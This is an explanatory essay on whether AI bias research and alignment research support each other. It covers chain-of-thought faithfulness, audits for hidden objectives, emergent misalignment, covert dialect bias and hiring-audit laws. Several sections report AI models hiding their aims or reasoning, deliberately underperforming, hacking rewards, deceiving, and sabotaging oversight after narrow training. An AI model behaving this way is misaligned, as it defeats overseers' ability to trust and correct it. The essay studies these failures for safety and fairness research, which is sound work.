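Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than reading its activations, but it only helps if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually drove the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing one detail of the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Social scientists have long used pairs of résumés in a similar way to test employers for discrimination.

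In 2023 Turpin and colleagues applied this idea to 2,592 questions about people who differ in an attribute such as race, age or disability. The text never contains the answer. In an example from *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026), one panellist uses a wheelchair, another has blonde hair, and the question is which of them knew her material. Turpin's team found that models sometimes relied on stereotypes that their reasoning didn't mention.

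In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and cited the candidates' age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations cited gender.

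Since GPT-3.5, developers have trained reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) planted cues in test questions. When a cue affected the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), found lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 acknowledging influential hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%.

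Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted these rates better than size did. The measured rates also depend on how responses are classified. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points.

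Reasoning models seem to have less of an advantage when the hidden influence is a social bias rather than a hint. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning before it answered, changed its decision depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender. The reasoning never acknowledged either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a counterpart without reasoning training on loan applications, and found the same number of unstated biases in both. So a good score on planted hints is weak evidence that a model's reasoning will reveal discrimination, and presumably weaker evidence that it will reveal an aim the model has learned to conceal.

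Luo and colleagues address the problem by changing the model's decision to match its explanation. A second model lists the facts in a question and deletes those the explanation does not cite as reasons. The first model then answers again from what is left. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced Qwen3.5-9B and what it cited rose from 0.27 to 0.87. The method suits bias well because it can delete an applicant's gender from an application. But deleting facts from a question would not remove a hidden aim, which is part of the model.

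Bias tests may also understate how well chain-of-thought monitoring would work against some dangerous behaviour. A model can choose a job applicant without writing out its reasoning and then produce a plausible justification. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A model probably needs written reasoning to carry out a multi-step break-in to a computer system, so a monitor might catch that even if it misses discrimination.

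There is, however, evidence against relying on monitoring a model's reasoning. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Monitoring also works only if people or other models can interpret the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. A monitor that worked on an earlier model would need to be tested again on Astra.

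### Looking for a fault nobody has named

Arcuschin and colleagues have partly automated the search for unknown biases. A language model reads 30 applications from a dataset and proposes factors that might sway a decision. The system then writes paired versions of the applications, with and without each factor, and runs them through the model being tested. It reports a factor if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

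They ran the system on seven models with 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It found the race and gender biases that Karvonen and Marks had identified by hand, and some that nobody had specified, such as a preference in QwQ-32B for job applicants who spoke Spanish. Most effects were a few percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion rather than a majority one. When they planted 40 secret biases in Gemma-3 27B, the system found 34.

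This is closer to an open-ended search, but the system tests only the factors that the first model generates, and in these experiments they were all details of an application. Dangerous behaviour might depend on something else, such as whether a model identifies its situation as a test.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, came from safety research. The researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking aim, then asked four teams who did not know the aim to find it. Three teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as uncovering 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and notes that not every team succeeded, even with tens of hours of work.

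One experiment with one planted aim can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Most of the faults have nothing to do with demographic bias. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using one extra tool at a time and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

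The main experiments differ in what the investigator knew at the start:

| Test | Known in advance | Left to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks, hiring | The attributes, with labelled examples | Their direction inside the model | Gap reduced to below 2.5 points |
| Marks and colleagues, biographies | The intended task | Features that don't serve the task | Accuracy in the worst group up from 24.4% to 76.0% |
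| Arcuschin and colleagues, planted biases | The decision and the applications | The factor that sways the decision | 34 of 40 found |
| The 2025 audit of a concealed aim | Neither the aim nor its triggers | The aim | Three of four teams succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | Neither the behaviour nor its triggers | The behaviour | 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

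The models and measures vary too much for a ranking, but the last row includes a direct test of sparse autoencoders, a tool that had worked on bias. They gave the investigator little benefit overall. For the model that faked programming solutions, they brought up a good clue, features about competitive programming problems. The investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never guessed that the model was hard-coding the expected test results. The investigator had no standard for deciding which features were suspicious, whereas a person in the biographies experiment could discard any feature that had nothing to do with being a professor or a nurse.

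Interpretability helped in some cases. On one model that argued against AI regulation, autoencoders raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But a tool with no access to the model's internals succeeded in 15. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target's replies. Similar prompting tools were the best overall, though their advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

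A direction inside a model can also track the wrong property. Sheshadri and colleagues made an "honesty" direction by comparing activations for honest and dishonest replies, much as Karvonen and Marks had done for race, and added it to the models' activations. The models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. The direction seems to have captured a readiness to confess at least as much as honesty. An auditor who didn't already know the models' real faults could easily have mistaken the extra confessions for success.

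One of the 14 behaviours is very close to a bias. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A paired test that changed the user's employer would expose this immediately, but the investigator rarely ran one when it had only ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because many of these invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. This comparison is the standard method for finding bias, and it worked very well once the invented users had suggested what to test.

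Other researchers are trying to produce hypotheses more directly. Kocher and colleagues compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions on ordinary web text and list the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give extra probability to "cake" even when the text is about something else. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone specifying what to look for. The method requires the earlier version of the model, which outsiders often don't have.

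Abilities that a model conceals may be even harder to find. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Even the better results come from faults that researchers planted through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to detect than faults that emerge more diffusely.

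## Does correcting a narrow fault make a model better behaved in general?

When developers find a fault in a model, they usually try to train it away. They change the model's behaviour by showing it better answers or rewarding it for giving them. If the improvement carried over to situations outside the training, work on fairness would also be work on alignment. For example, training racial bias out of a model would also make it a little less likely to deceive its operators.

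Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is the main reason to hope that correcting a narrow fault might improve a model's behaviour broadly too. But experiments in which a fault spreads don't show that a correction would, and the direct evidence on corrections is much less encouraging.

### How a bad lesson spreads

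Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They had fine-tuned language models, which means training finished models further on a small dataset. In each example, a user made an ordinary request for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

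*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley's team trained models on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two datasets contained almost the same text but differed in apparent intent, since one set of replies exposed a trusting user to attack and the other helped a student. The models seem to have learned from that intent as well as from the code.

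Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. The misbehaviour varies with the training data, though. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

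Developers would rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training without anyone writing a bad example. In preliminary experiments, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained to cheat on coding problems deceived, hallucinated and sabotaged oversight more. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found emergent misalignment in a model that hacked its reward during reinforcement learning.

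Preventing reward hacking is therefore the best example of narrow work with broad benefits. A developer who stops a model from learning to cheat on programming tests may also stop it from learning to deceive. But a developer who finds bias in a finished model has to correct something the model has already learned.

### How far it spreads, and why

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the broad misalignment caused by narrow training varied a good deal from one question to another, and that the model's activations before that training partly predicted where it would appear.

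Li and colleagues measured this on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, chosen because a model could plausibly answer each one in a harmful way. They ran every prompt through the model before fine-tuning and compared its activation with the average activation for the training examples:

distance = 1 − cos(activation for the prompt, average activation for the training examples)

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data drew less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. GPT-5.4's scores are a rough measure, since their correlation with human ratings was about 0.6 on a sample of 200 answers, but the pattern held in all 12 combinations.

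The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and the unpopular tastes as computer code with the same content, which reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If the model had learned a general lesson such as "be harmful", the format should not have mattered so much.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and their explanations have different implications for corrections.

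One explanation is that models already contain something like a malicious character, which bad training brings out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that training on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of directions in the model. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. If one internal character drives many kinds of misbehaviour, a correction that weakens it could help with all of them.

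Li and colleagues found evidence against a single character of this kind. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and on financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it misbehave more. Both results could be right if datasets share a direction only when they are similar. A correction would then help only within one family of faults.

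*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a less hopeful explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already had. On this account, the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general, so there is no reason to expect a narrow correction to teach it to behave well in general. The correction is itself narrow fine-tuning and could also erode alignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question of which explanation is right as open, partly because researchers have used such different training set-ups that they can't test one explanation against another.

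Some evidence also suggests that models learn the broad version of a bad lesson more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Corrections to bias, however, seem easier to learn narrowly, because a model can satisfy its trainers by changing only the behaviour they look at.

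### Repairing a model that training has just spoiled

The closest thing to evidence that a narrow correction can improve behavior more generally comes from repairing emergently misaligned models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* took a model that training on vulnerable code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on a small number of correct answers. This suppressed the misalignment even when the correct answers came from a different domain.

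According to the paper, this applies to one specific type of misalignment. The model had also behaved well until shortly before the repair, so the correct answers may only have returned it to that earlier state. A model that learned a bias from billions of pages of text has no earlier unbiased state to return to.

The repair may also be less robust than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternately on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. They tested it on eight harmless questions, collecting 50 answers to each. Training on risky advice sharply increased misaligned answers, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then reversed the effect, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again, so the safe training seemed to have made it almost immune.

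But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid repair largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again after safe training. The study covers only one model and one small set of questions, so it doesn't refute the other repairs, but those experiments need to rule out answer length as an explanation.

Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. Their model gave bad answers to innocent questions, but its handling of dangerous ones hardly changed. So even two tests of safety, leaving fairness aside, can give conflicting results for the same model.

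### Corrections that change only what people can see

Developers have spent years training models not to express bias, so bias offers a direct test of whether correcting one fault reduces others. Researchers distinguish overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt only hints at one. If correcting overt bias doesn't reduce covert bias against the same people, it is unlikely to reduce deception or sabotage.

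In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used African American English as the hint. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in that dialect and one in standardised American English, and asked what the writer was like. One text might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". No prompt mentioned race. They also used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

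Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people since 1933. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standardised English. When the defendant was a convicted murderer, they chose the death sentence for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standardised English. These last figures come from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

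The team studied the effect of alignment training by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated each model's five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: prompts name African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: prompts use the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

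GPT-3.5's strongest associations included "brilliant" and "passionate" when prompts named African Americans, but "lazy" and "dirty" when prompts only used African American English. The small change in the covert score was not statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap grew because overt stereotypes improved, while covert ones did not get measurably worse. The two models may also have differed in more than human feedback, and the comparison used few measurements, so it could have missed a modest improvement in covert stereotypes. It does rule out a covert improvement as large as the overt one.

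A likely reason is that developers and raters knew to look for overt racism, while hardly anyone checked for prejudice against a dialect. The feedback may also have carried some of that prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and often preferred the mainstream version. A model trained on such reward scores would learn to speak well of a group while also learning that its dialect is worse.

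Dialect is only one kind of hint. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. When a question invited a stereotype but didn't give enough facts to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

Bai and colleagues then adapted a test that psychologists use on people. The model gets a shuffled list of words and has to write "black" or "white" next to each. In one run, GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, all trained on human feedback, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make small decisions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to pick Ben to lead a workshop on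 management and Julia to lead one on weddings.

The word lists may not reveal much. The test forces a choice, so a slight preference can produce a very lopsided list, and "black" has negative uses unrelated to race. Psychologists have also argued for years about what the human version of the test measures. The decisions are stronger evidence. They were less biased than the word lists, but they still disadvantaged marginalised groups on average.

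### What newer models do

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning before the answer. For a stereotype about careers, the score is:

score = share of career words given to men + share of family words given to women − 1

An even split scores 0 and a completely stereotyped list scores 1. If a model assigns five of seven career words to men and five of seven family words to women, it scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

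| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all the models were still clearly biased. Reasoning removed about 70% of the measured bias in the GPT and Claude models and almost none in the other two. The GPT row compares two different models, and Llama reasoned only because the prompt told it to, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

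Apsel and Jones also tested words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear near positive or negative words. "Cause", for example, tends to precede words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. Among the stereotypes, it helped most with the link between race and guilt, which is widely recognised as harmful, and least with skin tone, where words such as "dark" have other meanings. The models that improved may have detected and avoided familiar stereotypes, a narrow correction that does not seem to extend to learned associations in general.

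*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports better results on questions that hint at a person's group through characteristics instead of naming it. Three closed models, including GPT-5-mini, were highly accurate and showed almost no bias when the text supplied the answer. But these questions are an easy version of the test, because a model that reads well can answer them correctly whatever it associates with the group.

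Dialect bias also persists in newer models, though it may be small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found it in ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. To check for noise, the study replaced the dialect cue with a trivial personal preference. Dialect shifted the scores 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as this preference did, and the low end of that range is hard to tell from noise. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models rated tweets in pairs than when they rated them one at a time. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them, so a test that scores each person separately could understate the bias.

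### Can one score stand for both agendas?

Besides testing whether training on one fault changes another, researchers can compare many models to see whether the fairer ones are also safer in other ways. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the data for part of such a comparison to find out whether tests described as safety tests measured anything besides how capable a model was. If the tests didn't, a company could build a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

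Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and logic. Rescale each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differ most (the first principal component). A model's value on this combination is its capability score. Among 26 chat models it captured about 71% of all the variation in the test results.
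3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Answering correctly despite a stereotype | 76.8% |
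| Discrim-Eval | Equal decisions for different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, answer not in the text | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The three main bias tests all had low correlations with capability. This counts against the idea that more capable models are fairer because they understand racism better, and it means that bias tests are mostly not prone to safetywashing. The exception is the version of BBQ with the answer in the text, which largely measures reading comprehension. Its designers meant it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, had reported it as a safety result.

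A low correlation with capability doesn't establish that fairness is unrelated to other kinds of safety, since two properties can both be independent of capability and still go together. But the published figures do set limits. If two tests have correlations *a* and *b* with capability on the same models, the correlation between the tests must lie within:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For Discrim-Eval (*a* = 0.332) and sycophancy (*b* = −0.668), this gives a range from −0.92 to 0.48. So among these models, the ones that treated groups most equally could have been anywhere from somewhat less sycophantic to much more sycophantic, but they can't have been reliably less sycophantic. A single "responsible AI" score that averaged the two would hide that sycophancy got worse as models grew more capable.

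The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation as training methods change. Comparing models also can't show what would happen if a developer trained the bias out of one of them. The version of Discrim-Eval that Ren and colleagues used names people's groups explicitly, so it measures overt bias. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models showed less overt prejudice and more covert prejudice, so measuring bias may take more than one score.

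### What a developer may infer from a fairness test

A model that passes a fairness test probably treats people alike when they are presented as they were in the test. The developer shouldn't assume it will still do so when a dialect replaces a name, a ranking replaces a rating, or reasoning is switched off to save money. GPT-4 did well to score 98% on questions that lacked the facts for an answer, but that score didn't predict the bias it showed in the word-list and workshop tests. It is therefore sensible to test the model in the form customers will use.

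Passing a bias test is almost no evidence about whether a model will deceive people, sabotage work or resist oversight. None of these experiments trained bias out of a model and then checked whether it had become more honest. Such training might improve behavior more broadly if it changed how the model makes decisions rather than how it talks about groups. This is still a guess, based on the security-course control, which suggests that models learn from the apparent purpose of their training examples.

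A developer may learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. Suppose a model treated applicants equally last month but discriminates after fine-tuning on company data. Training that teaches a model one bad behavior can cause others, so the developer has a reason to check for other faults, beginning with prompts that resemble the new data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends measuring the change from the original model and fine-tuning a second copy on matched harmless data for comparison. The developer needs both to tell whether the new data caused the fault or the model already had it.

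## Do audits and disclosure rules written for biased systems work for frontier models?

A developer that finds a fault in its own model may prefer to keep quiet about it. Legislators can require companies to publish information about their systems, or to hire an outsider to conduct an audit, which examines a system or its developer against a stated standard. New York City applied both requirements to hiring software out of concern about discrimination. Lawmakers are now applying them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

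Experience with hiring tools is useful for deciding whom an audit law should cover, who may pay the auditor and what the auditor gets to see. It is much less useful for deciding what to measure, because a bias audit estimates how often common events, such as rejections, happen, while a safety evaluation has to show that something very harmful almost never happens.

### From model cards to system cards

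Researchers concerned with bias promoted two kinds of short document, datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and whom it covers. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works, preferably with separate results for different groups of people. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their frontier models. System cards are usually much longer, and also report tests for dangerous abilities and describe safeguards.

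Internal reviews have changed in a similar way. In an internal bias audit, a company checks a product against its own principles before release. For frontier models, many safety researchers want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a model card, developers can report that a model makes more mistakes about one group and leave readers to judge, but in a safety case they have to explain why the evidence is good enough.

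Illinois has made some of this disclosure compulsory. SB 315, its 2026 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But readers of a system card usually can't repeat the tests, so they have to take the developer's word for the results, a problem that outside auditors are supposed to solve.

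### How New York audits a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that violations can cost up to $1,500 each per day.

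The main result of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. That is well below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect.

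However, Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. The employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. City guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, though a low ratio could still count against them in court. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, regardless of intent.

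Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. This is a poor measure if the employer interviews only the top 10%, because two groups can be equally likely to beat the median while one of them gets nearly all the highest scores.

### What employers published

Few employers published audits. Groves and colleagues counted only nineteen in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report, and such software often includes automated screening.

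As far as the researchers knew, the city kept no public collection of the audits. Some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers looked for 2024 successors to the 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13.

The published results were also hard to interpret. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculation leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between:

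*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Both ends of this range are cases in which all the unknown applicants belong to the group. At the lower end, the tool rejected them all, and at the upper end, it selected them all.

For example, suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. If there are also 250 applicants of unknown sex and all of them are women, the women's rate could be as low as 450/1,250 = 36% if none were selected, or as high as 700/1,250 = 56% if all were. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12, so the audit can't establish whether the tool meets the four-fifths benchmark.

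Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

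About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases the auditor had given imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, which can't reveal anything about the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses.

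Commercial auditors have noticed some of the same problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the auditing company Eticas, built software to automate the audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they discuss the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself as issues for cities and states writing similar laws.

### What the city enforced

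The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

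The complaint system worked badly too. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out audits under the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test calls are misrouted. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about.

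The department has since become stronger under a new commissioner, who announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026. The mayor also plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The new staff could check an impact ratio. But the biggest case that WilmerHale describes, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, so it is weak evidence of how the department will treat bias audits.

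### Why the audits were so uninformative

Employers largely decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer may decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and so publish nothing. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh the score, so they can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues, whose work Gerchick and colleagues describe, call this "null compliance".

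The published audits are also a poor sample of hiring tools in general, because employers who expect a bad result have more reason to conclude that the law doesn't cover them.

The employer also hires the auditor. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool. This may be because the auditor wanted to please its clients, or because clients didn't publish failing results.

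Finally, auditors depend on the employer for evidence. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law and its rules mostly leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law left companies room to cherry-pick.

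Access matters even more for a frontier model. An auditor of a hiring tool can learn a lot from complete records of past decisions, but the failures people fear most from a frontier model may not have happened yet. An auditor who can only send prompts can't compare the model with an earlier version or check whether the developer left out an embarrassing test. But inside access doesn't guarantee a better audit. When Sheshadri and colleagues looked for hidden faults, prompting tools did better overall than tools for examining a model's internals.

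### What the newer laws change

Few lawmakers have copied New York City's bias audit requirement. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, instead requires notices to applicants and employees, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois seems to require the same of employers, and it also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. Yet Illinois requires outside audits of the largest frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York State does.

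| | Who must have an audit | What the auditor checks | Who hires the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers whose tool meets the definition | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | The employer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above a computing and a revenue threshold | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework | The developer |
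| California, SB 813 | Nobody | The risks of a system, or the controls it needs to comply with state law | Anyone who wants an audit |
| White House accord | Six companies that volunteered | Whether the company's safety controls work | The company |

The Illinois law leaves developers much less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, because its thresholds don't depend on how a company describes its staff's habits. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must be audited, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But computing power and revenue are only proxies for danger, so a small company with a dangerous model would not need an audit.

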